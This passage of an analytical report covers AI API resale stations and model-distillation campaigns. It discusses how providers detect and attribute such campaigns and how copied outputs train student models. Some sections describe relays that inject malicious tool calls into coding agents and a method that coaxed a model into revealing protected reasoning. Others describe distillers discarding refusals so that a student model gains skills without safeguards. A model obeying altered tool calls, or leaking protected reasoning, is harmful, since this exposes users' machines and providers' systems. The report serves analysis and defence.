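Qian describes a common complaint that stations take orders for an expensive model and quietly use a cheaper one. Zhang and colleagues tested this between September and December 2025. They identified 17 proxies and tested three, using 24 combinations of seller and model, though Qian says they audited 17. For each combination, they sent a set of questions and compared the answers with those typical of known models, a method called fingerprinting.

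Eleven of the 24 failed, and another three matched the right model only loosely. Two of the sellers offered GPT-5 but gave answers that resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on services they had built themselves, it was right 96% of the time. The failures are therefore good evidence that the three sellers substituted models, but they do not show how common substitution is across the whole market.

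In Zhang and colleagues' most quoted result, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on a set of medical exam questions through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Qian presents this as model swapping, but the fingerprints matched the correct Gemini model in all three cases, so a buyer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sellers may have reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money.

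In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and more sellers. They chose questions that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 answered correctly and cheaper models tended to get wrong, then put them to 20 relays. Seven of the ten low-price relays gave noticeably different results from the official API for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. One low-price relay answered 41% of its Opus questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official model.

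The price difference could be due to chance, since a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time if price made no difference. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and quality in their smaller sample. Paying more may improve a buyer's odds, but price is not a reliable way to judge a seller.

Passing such a test does not prove much either. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of a related model, GPT-6 Luna, and their method detected it only 4% of the time. When they retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, seven switched between pass and fail. Their sample includes only relays that have an English-language site and accept cards or PayPal, so it leaves out much of the Chinese market that Qian describes.

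Stations can also overcharge while advertising a low price per token. Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to the relays and the official APIs, and five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra input tokens. At $5 per million input tokens, 60,000 extra tokens would add 30 cents to a request. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the relays had added hidden instructions or reported false counts, but at one relay they confirmed from the account balance that the customer paid for the extra tokens.

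Coding tools expose their users to a more serious risk. These tools carry out tool calls, which are the model's instructions to run a command or change a file, and a station can alter those instructions before they reach the user. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 such intermediaries, which found that nine inserted malicious tool calls and 18 misused credentials that passed through them. Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 replies, but they used simple requests that might not have triggered an attack. The risk at any one station may be small, but a single malicious command could give an attacker control of a developer's computer.

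Sharing an account can also expose customers' data to one another. Wallstreetcn describes a user of a shared account who found that the model could retrieve files that strangers had uploaded on the same account. An employee who uses a station for work may therefore expose their employer's code to other customers as well as to the operator.

Sellers may also disappear. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they wrote, and the operators of 15 did not clearly identify themselves. Wallstreetcn reports that groups of small stations close when OpenAI bans many accounts, and that others disappear with customers' deposits when sales peak. Police can also end a service suddenly, as when Shanghai police detained one operator in May 2026. A buyer who prepays for a year of cheap tokens is unlikely to get a refund in any of these cases.

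### Selling customers' transcripts

A distiller who buys a station's saved exchanges needs no account with the provider, so the provider has no distiller's account to close. A record of one coding session might contain the customer's request, the code, the model's failed attempts and the version that worked. The provider sees only the original customers' work, spread across the station's pooled accounts.

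A partner in a website that tests relays told Wallstreetcn that many stations had received requests to sell user data, mainly from third parties who wanted it for distillation. The partner also said most stations kept no such data because they knew selling it was illegal. Operators would have an obvious reason to say this even if it were false.

Evidence of actual sales is much weaker. Qian found datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but their source is unclear. A station could have supplied them, but so could anyone with an ordinary account. Lenhard quotes an anonymous forum user who claimed that specialist intermediaries served Chinese companies distilling Claude and that big players earned hundreds of thousands a day. The user named no companies, and the intermediaries might have been selling access to the model rather than saved transcripts.

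Later articles can make the evidence look broader than it is. Okta cites Qian's article for the claim that prompts bring in additional revenue. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, another summary of Qian's work, states as fact that proxies sell their logs, though it later warns that some of the claims have not been independently confirmed. Qian's article is cautious about whether data is sold systematically, but it also says that user data "demonstrably enters downstream markets". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, since none of these sources documents a contract, a payment or a file traced to a particular station.

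Some developers told Qian that stations use low prices to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. That may be true of some stations, but low prices alone do not prove it, because in the example above, a shared subscription could allow a 90% discount without any sale of data.

A transfer station could collect enough exchanges to interest a distiller. If a station had 900 active users, like the one Kirk describes, and each made 50 exchanges a day, it would collect 45,000 a day. It would need about a year to collect the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese laboratories, and ten such stations would need about five weeks. The figure of 50 is a guess, and many of the exchanges would be trivial or repetitive.

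A buyer of transcripts could not choose the questions. Like the station's other customers, the buyer might also be misled about the model, since a file sold as Claude's work could include answers from a cheaper one. The transcripts would lack the model's full reasoning if the provider had hidden or summarised it.

Wu and colleagues note that testing a relay's answers cannot reveal whether the relay keeps them. A researcher could instead send distinctive, invented text through a station and later look for it in datasets offered for sale. Finding it would show that the text had leaked, though not necessarily who sold it, and failing to find it would mean little. A provider that obtained one of these datasets and still had its own records could learn more by matching the replies to the accounts that received them. If the replies came from hundreds of accounts in the same pool, that would be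 strong evidence that the station or its supplier had kept the logs.

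## Recognising a distillation campaign and attributing it

To stop a distillation campaign hidden in a transfer station's ordinary traffic, a provider has to notice that someone is systematically collecting outputs, and preferably identify them. The public evidence on how to do this comes mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which can see the traffic but have released very few of the records behind their published conclusions.

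### Signs of a campaign

A single request is rarely enough to identify a distillation campaign. Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had seen repeatedly, which asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. A legitimate customer, such as a consultancy, might send the same prompt. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

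The skills a campaign targets can also help identify it. The laboratories that Anthropic accused in February 2026 concentrated on programming, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning, which are among the most valuable skills to teach a model. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide and asked for censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Many companies use a model to grade their own chatbot's answers, but few outside China would need the political rewrites.

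Distillation campaigns can also have broad targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one against Gemini whose questions covered a wide variety of tasks. An instruction about the language of the model's reasoning revealed the campaign, and Google inferred that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

Accounts under one operator tend to behave alike. The DeepSeek accounts sent traffic in identical patterns at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Campaigns also move quickly to new models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A business usually tests a new model before moving live work to it, though an enthusiastic programmer may switch within minutes.

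Honest customers can show several of these signs at once. A company comparing models sends thousands of test questions in one format, and a coding tool attaches the same long instructions to every user's request. The signs can also come from abuse that doesn't involve distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. The studio sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks from a fleet of throwaway accounts, most of them tied to Chinese proxy networks, and used standing instructions to take each conversation through fixed stages. A detector that looked only at volume, repetition and linked accounts could easily have flagged this as distillation.

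Repeated prompts are also becoming a less reliable sign of distillation. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as their own models' work, and saved exchanges for training. It says Xiaomi replayed saved customer conversations through Claude. Customers wrote these requests for their own tasks, so the requests would not share a template unless the laboratory added one. Anthropic did find that a pipeline it attributes to Alibaba inserted a fixed instruction into every request.

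*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, sorts the signals of distillation into what the requester asks for, who they are, where the request comes from and how they behave over time. Suppose 5,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers, and one signal appears on 90% of those accounts and 1% of the rest. If the provider flagged every account with that signal, it would flag 4,500 distillers' accounts and 9,950 others, so fewer than a third of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers. Combining signals helps, but sometimes less than it appears to.

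If the provider then required a second sign, equally accurate and independent of the first, 4,050 distillers' accounts and only about 100 others would remain. But shared payment methods and synchronised timing are not independent, because every account in a station's pool may show both, whoever is using it. A provider gains more by combining one of them with the content of the requests.

### The campaigns disclosed so far

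OpenAI made the earliest accusations. It began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that OpenAI was investigating DeepSeek and others.

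In a memo on 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that it had seen accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways round its access restrictions, including third-party routers that masked where requests came from. In Reuters' account of the memo, carried by The News, OpenAI also says that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically for distillation.

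Google described the campaign against Gemini on the same day. It had identified over 100,000 prompts, and said its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the model's reasoning. Google did not name anyone, but it reported extraction attempts by private companies and researchers around the world, so the practice is not confined to China. CNAS at one point lists Google among the companies that have attributed campaigns to particular Chinese entities, which contradicts Google's report and CNAS's own earlier description of it.

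Anthropic followed on 23 February, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House made a similar accusation against China in April.

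In a letter to two US senators, Anthropic next accused operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Reuters). eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates the letter to 10 June and puts the number of accounts at almost 25,000.

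In September Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. This period overlaps with the one in the letter by five weeks, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter took place after 1 May, at least 122 million would be left for the eight weeks after 5 June. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the letter. Either the campaign's daily traffic more than tripled after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later found traffic that it had missed. Anthropic does not say which, but it reports that when it banned one large pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

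Anthropic's September report also accuses six other Chinese laboratories. It gives counts for four of them:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
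| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

DeepSeek's campaign had more than three times the daily rate of Moonshot's, although Moonshot's total was almost twice as large. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether DeepSeek's rate was the same before and after those two weeks. Both companies' figures presumably include requests they forwarded from customers. If so, the totals partly reflect how busy their own services were.

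The remaining two companies are SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of users' exchanges with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries. This allegation is much more specific than the forum posts and developers' rumours about stations selling logs because it identifies the buyer, though it does not identify the vendors or include a price.

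According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to run its own proxy service. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to collect customers' exchanges with the models, because the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and not MiniMax's own. The hidden ownership is better evidence of this purpose than the product range, because an ordinary reseller might also offer only these models, which its customers cannot easily buy elsewhere.

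The most recent case is described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September. OpenAI dates the earliest activity to the first week of July and says the operators manipulated the model into revealing protected reasoning, without breaking its encryption or entering its databases. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest was connected.

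### What the volumes mean for detection

Many of these totals look unremarkable when divided among the accounts. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but over a month this would be about 22 a day, which a programmer with a coding tool could exceed in an afternoon. A usage limit strict enough to stop such an account would also stop many honest customers.

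Accounts varied widely around this average. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 each.

At Alibaba's peak, more than 3,500 accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That is about 860 per account per day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Nobody types that many requests, but a coding agent might send them because it makes a new request after each step of a task. This volume justifies a closer look at an individual account but doesn't prove misuse. Thousands of accounts working at this rate together are much harder to explain as legitimate use, particularly if they are new or claim to belong to unrelated people.

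At the other extreme, the 4,000 users in OpenAI's case sent an average of four prompts each over two days. Any volume limit low enough to catch them would have been too strict for real customers. OpenAI found them through a pattern their prompts shared.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's case, 24–25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |
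| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba, in the June letter | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Zhipu, collecting reasoning traces | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | 860 |

These averages assume that every account was active throughout, which is unlikely when a provider is continually banning accounts. The figures in the June letter work out to about 1,150 exchanges per account in total. An account running at Alibaba's peak rate would have reached that total in a day and a half. So the average of 26 a day could come from quiet accounts that lasted for weeks, or from very busy ones that Anthropic soon closed.

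Anthropic can tell from its logs whether the accounts were quiet and long-lived or busy and active for only a day, and anyone judging its defences should ask which. Long-lived accounts would mean that it needs better ways to link accounts. Short-lived ones would mean that it detects abuse quickly but lets the same operator open new accounts too easily.

### Working out who is responsible

A provider can act against a campaign without knowing who ran it, but it needs to know in order to ban a whole organisation, sue or go to the government. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns to specific laboratories with "high confidence" from network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Each kind of evidence can point to the wrong organisation when a station mixes its customers' traffic.

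A relayed request carries the network address of the station, or of a home internet connection that the station uses to disguise itself. Most of the accounts in the network that Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic also investigated an account used to write a grant application for research on poxviruses, and found that it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. The customers had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, and one of them had written the application in about an hour. An investigator who assumed that the account had a single user would have attributed all of those messages to the person who wrote the application.

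The same problem affects the counts. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If it credited every exchange on those accounts to Alibaba, the total of 151 million is too high. To count accurately, Anthropic would have to attribute each request separately. The fixed instruction in Alibaba's pipeline would have made this easier, because Anthropic could count the requests that contained it. Anthropic has not published its counting method.

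Request metadata is the information that accompanies a prompt, such as details of the software that sent it. It can reveal more than an address if the station passes it on unchanged. Anthropic matched metadata from one campaign to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but did not say which details matched. A station can remove or alter metadata, and in principle someone could forge it to implicate a rival.

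Even accurate metadata identifies who sent a request more reliably than why they sent it. An engineer at a Chinese laboratory who uses Claude to fix a bug breaks Anthropic's regional rules but is not distilling the model. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude for this kind of development work as well as for distillation. Investigators therefore also have to read the requests and check that the people they have identified were collecting outputs in bulk.

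In this market, accounts that share infrastructure, such as servers, payment cards, email domains or software, may have only a supplier or an open-source gateway in common. CNAS notes that the three campaigns from February used similar methods and suggests that they were "possibly coordinated". But the campaigns would look just as similar if the three laboratories had bought access from the same few wholesalers without coordinating.

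Reports from other companies help because a developer sees only part of a campaign. CNAS explains that a developer sees almost everything about requests to its own API, but may see little or nothing of requests to the same model on a cloud platform. Amazon, for instance, promises customers not to share their inputs or outputs with the models' developers. If a distiller uses several hosts, each host sees only some of the requests.

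Agreement between companies about who ran a campaign adds evidence only to the extent that they reached their conclusions independently. If one company tells another that an address belongs to a laboratory, and the second then finds that address in its logs, both may name the laboratory based on the same clue. Just Security treats OpenAI's February memo as corroboration of Anthropic's disclosure. This is reasonable because OpenAI was describing accounts on its own service and wrote before Anthropic published, though the companies may have exchanged information privately.

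OpenAI and Anthropic both accuse Moonshot of using a method that moved protected reasoning from one conversation into another, and both date it to the summer of 2026. But Anthropic says that DeepSeek also used the method, and outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August, so the method alone cannot identify Moonshot. As Johnson points out, OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot, and it told CyberScoop that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

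Timing can support an attribution but is weak evidence on its own. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with MiniMax's public product plans, and detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic also noticed that most of Xiaomi's activity began as a free trial of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending, and suggests that Xiaomi may have offered the trial to collect conversations. Companies offer free trials for many other reasons, and Anthropic words this suggestion more cautiously than its other findings.

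The accusation that Moonshot's own service forwards requests to Claude would be fairly easy to test directly. An investigator could send the service a request containing an invented phrase, and Anthropic could search its logs for that phrase. A match would be strong evidence, however many proxies the request had passed through. Anthropic does not say whether it tried this. If it did, publishing the result would persuade outsiders more than another statement of high confidence, and would reveal little about how it detects other campaigns.

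### The US government's advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in an advisory that eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* dates to 8 September 2026. Anthropic accused five of these companies that month too, along with Xiaomi and SenseTime. It did not accuse StepFun, so the case against StepFun is the hardest of the six for an outsider to check.

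The agencies list the models that each company allegedly copied and the skills it wanted, such as legal work, software engineering and creative writing. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, they don't give the number of accounts, dates for individual campaigns or samples of traffic. They may have classified intelligence or confidential company records that they cannot publish, but readers can judge the advisory only by its contents, and its dates are inconsistent.

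According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled 12 listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of those models did not exist yet when DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025.

| Teacher models in the DeepSeek list | When they came out | First DeepSeek release that could realistically have used them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
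| Claude 3.7 and the Gemini 2.5 previews | February to April 2025 | The updates to V3 (March 2025) and R1 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 | May and July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1 at a stretch, otherwise V3.2-Exp (September 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not OpenAI product names. The agencies probably meant GPT-4o mini or the small versions of GPT-4.1.

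Part of the problem disappears if "R1 and V3" means every model that DeepSeek released under those names, because each teacher on the list came out in time for at least one of them. But the agencies describe R1 as released in early 2025, and they say that the distillation ended in mid-2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not come out until 29 September, so either the list or the period must be wrong. The drafters may have attached a list covering a longer period to an earlier set of dates.

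The mistake limits what the advisory can prove, though it does not show that DeepSeek is innocent. None of the Claude, Gemini or Grok models on the list was available when the original R1 came out, so the list cannot support a claim that DeepSeek built R1 by copying them. The only models on the list that could have been teachers for the original R1 are OpenAI's older ones.

MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model in late 2025. M2 came out in October and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the claim can be correct only if it refers to the M2.1 update in December.

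Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so training on its outputs would normally be allowed. The list also includes GPT-3, whose original versions OpenAI had withdrawn well before the campaign allegedly began in mid-2025.

The claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is more important and harder to assess. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models. It describes Zhipu trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and giving up, while the customer requests Moonshot forwarded went overwhelmingly to Opus. The agencies may have evidence from a cloud platform or another source that Anthropic lacks. Unless they publish it, readers cannot reconcile the two accounts.

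The agencies also conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. They put the scale at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. At that rate, a million exchanges would contain 9 billion to 25 billion tokens, so the agencies' description would fit a campaign much smaller than those Anthropic had already disclosed. The volume also doesn't show how much a company's models learned from the data it collected.

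As further support, the agencies call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. People who quoted this as the full cost of the model were wrong, but in the paper that gives the figure, DeepSeek says that it covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, including those on data.

The agencies' most serious political claim is that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". They give no reason for the claim alongside it. Knowing about the campaigns would also be far less serious than directing them. The accusations have been in the news since early 2025, so the government could have learned of them there.

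### What the accused companies have said

DeepSeek gave its most detailed answer about R1 in September 2025, before most of these accusations. In material published with its R1 paper in *Nature*, it said it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs. It acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that its own model might have learned from them indirectly.

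This explanation is plausible, because such text is all over the web, and it could account for some resemblance between the models. But it conflicts with the agencies' claim that DeepSeek ran an organised campaign to generate training data for R1. It also does not address OpenAI's later allegation that employees wrote code to collect outputs, or Anthropic's account of what happened in 2026.

DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's February memo. CyberScoop asked Moonshot about OpenAI's September accusation and did not receive a reply that day. The lack of a reply is not evidence of guilt in either case, since a company may need more time to check what its staff did than a reporter's deadline allows.

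A useful reply would have to be specific. Moonshot could say whether its service ever sent customers' requests to Claude, and let an outside auditor check its server records. Alibaba could say whether the traffic came from its staff, from contractors or from strangers on the same station. Anthropic would have to give each company enough detail, such as dates, times and sample requests, to find the activity in its own records.

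## How collected outputs are turned into training

A provider that knows who collected a million exchanges still has to work out what a student model could learn from them. The exchanges might contain worked solutions for the student to copy word for word, or single-digit scores for the student's own attempts. Their value depends on how much of the teacher model's behaviour they record and on what the student can already do.

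### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. In classical distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns from all of these probabilities. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, in this case the cross-entropy:

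L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for option i and qᵢ is the student's. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues also raised the "temperature", a setting that evens out the probabilities, so that the student would learn more from the teacher's unlikely options. At a temperature of 2, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 47%, 33% and 19%.

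This method needs the teacher's full probabilities, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that APIs don't expose them. Some APIs have returned probabilities for a few of the likeliest tokens, but a distiller usually gets only the text. The student then learns to predict that text, with this loss:

L = −Σₜ log qₜ(yₜ)

Here yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, and qₜ(yₜ) is the probability the student assigned to that token after seeing the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. This is supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further to reproduce example answers. It needs only a file of prompts and the teacher's replies, so saved logs from a transfer station would be enough.

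Suppose the shop with the email sorter receives the message "My kettle came a week late and the lid is cracked", and each label is a single token. The probabilities below are invented.

| Label | Teacher | Student before training | Effect of learning from all the probabilities | Effect of learning from the answer "faulty goods" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty goods | 60% | 50% | Rises | Rises sharply |
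| Late delivery | 30% | 20% | Rises | Falls |
| Refund | 10% | 30% | Falls | Falls |

With natural logarithms, the classical loss starts at 1.02 and reaches its minimum of 0.90 when the student matches the teacher. The loss on the single answer starts at 0.69 and reaches zero only if the student becomes certain that the label is "faulty goods". Training on the single answer therefore lowers the student's probability for "late delivery", which would have to rise to match the teacher's.

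If the shop asked the same question hundreds of times and the teacher's answers varied in line with its probabilities, about 60% would be "faulty goods" and 30% "late delivery". The average loss would then be almost the same as the classical loss. Few distillers would pay for that many repeats, but a student trained on thousands of similar emails gets some of the same benefit.

### Answers

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested the simplest form of distillation from text. A teacher model with 14 billion parameters (weights) answered 10,000 prompts once each: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 on open-ended tasks. Jiang then fine-tuned a student model half the teacher's size on the answers for three passes.

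A student model can learn from a teacher's answers which facts to include, how to lay out a reply and what tone to take. It learns most about whatever the prompts cover, so a developer can target particular skills by choosing which prompts to use and how many, as CNAS notes. A distiller has little reason to keep the teacher's refusals, and leaving them out is one way a student can gain the teacher's skills without its safeguards.

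The student must already understand the questions and be able to write something close to the answers, because a few thousand examples can't replace the trillions of tokens from which a model first learns language and general knowledge. Even a capable student may not benefit. Interconnects reports many cases in which outputs from a particular teacher unexpectedly made the student worse, and calls distillation "fundamentally a research problem".

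### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model produces while working out an answer. For 17 × 24, the final answer is 408, while a trace might go through 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a weak student may be unable to produce 408 immediately but find each smaller step easy. A trace gives it those steps to copy. On harder problems, a trace may also show the teacher checking a result, finding an error and trying another method, none of which appears in the final answer.

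Jiang measured the effect by removing the working from the teacher's answers before training the student on them. The student scored 31.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 67.8% when the working was included. Its programming score did not fall, probably because a finished program already contains most of the steps needed to learn from it.

In the mathematics experiment, Jiang had switched off the teacher's separate reasoning mode, so the experiment removed the working shown in ordinary answers, not a hidden trace. Some of the gap in scores is probably there because training on bare answers made the student worse. Before any distillation, the student's developers had reported a score of 75.5% on the larger test from which MATH-500 comes. If that score is comparable with Jiang's MATH-500 results, even the complete answers did not improve the student's mathematics, and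 the bare answers taught it to stop showing its working.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* compares student models that learned coding and defensive security from exact reasoning traces with students that learned from high-level summaries. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the students that learned from exact traces did better. They kept this advantage after a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

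Training on traces may also improve a student model in subjects the traces barely cover. Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can help a student gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about either. A student that gets better at checking its own work could use that skill in almost any field.

This helps to explain why so many campaigns have targeted traces, which providers often hide or summarise. Anthropic says that Alibaba converted traces from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 into fine-tuning data for its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. The earlier campaign that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek used prompts asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. The written reasoning may differ from how Claude reached the answer, but a student model can still learn from it if the steps are sound.

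A student model benefits from reasoning traces only if it can follow each step and handle long texts. If it cannot do the individual steps, it may copy the style of careful reasoning and still get the wrong answer.

### Coding sessions and tool use

A record of a coding session alternates between the model's commands and the computer's replies. For example, the model runs a test, reads the error, opens a file, changes a line and runs the test again. Trainers usually calculate the loss only on the model's part, because the student model needs to learn which command to give, not how to predict the computer's replies.

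Records of sessions in which a model uses tools can teach a student model when to search, which file to open, what to do after an error and when to stop. In February 2026, Interconnects considered Claude Opus 4.6 unusually good at such work and therefore a valuable teacher, but expected its advantage to shrink within months as other models caught up. The student needs reasonable programming skills, a context window long enough for the whole session and software that gives it similar tools.

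A saved session shows only one route through a task. Anthropic says Xiaomi also used Claude to reconstruct the developers' working environments from the transcripts. With the files and tools restored, a student model can attempt the same task in its own way, and a trainer can check whether the resulting program works. Xiaomi used the replayed sessions for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Grading

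A laboratory can also have the teacher score the student's answers. Suppose the student writes eight answers to a legal question and the teacher scores each out of ten against a written guide. Training then makes the answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. The training uses no answers written by the teacher, but it still counts as distillation because the student learns from the teacher's scores, which are also outputs.

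A student model can learn from a teacher model's marks to write clearly or support its arguments well, which an automatic test can't check. It can also learn the teacher's grading errors. If the teacher gives long answers too much credit, the student will learn to write long answers.

Grading works only if the student sometimes does well. When all eight answers get the same mark, none is above average and the student learns nothing from the question. A student that solves a certain kind of problem 5% of the time has about a 34% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but the chance is under 1% if it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts.

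In the grading that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek, Claude served as a reward model, the part of a reinforcement learning system that supplies the scores. According to Interconnects, it is extremely unlikely that these scores went directly into a live training run, because the requests came through so many scattered accounts. A live run has to stop or change graders whenever the provider bans an account. It would be more practical to collect the scores in advance and use them to choose training examples or to train a separate grader, which the laboratory could run itself.

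### Writing tasks and cleaning data

Reinforcement learning needs many problems at the right level of difficulty, and Anthropic says that some distillers want outputs mainly to produce tens of thousands of such problems. The teacher might write a programming exercise together with tests that check the solution. The student attempts the exercise and the tests score the attempt, so the student can learn without seeing the teacher's solution. The laboratory relies on the teacher to choose problems worth practising, but it needs the equipment to run the attempts and a student that can already solve some of the problems.

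A laboratory may copy even less when it uses the teacher to clean data, though it must already have data worth cleaning. The teacher can remove duplicates, fix formatting, filter out weak examples or tidy up rambling conversations. Interconnects describes most distillation as work of this kind, which uses many tokens to produce a few good ones.

Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and says Zhipu used most of them to clean outputs it had already distilled. One answer might pass through the teacher model several times, so the total is not a count of the separate answers Zhipu copied.

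A single project can use different teacher models for these jobs. Anthropic says that Zhipu's researchers used public records of software flaws to build hacking challenges, collected solutions from another US company's model and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. Each provider would have seen only part of this, and Anthropic might have mistaken the grading requests for an ordinary evaluation.

A laboratory can use a teacher model's outputs for purposes other than training data. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. This may have sped up the work, but searching the student model for traces of Claude's answers would not reveal it.

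### The limits of imitation

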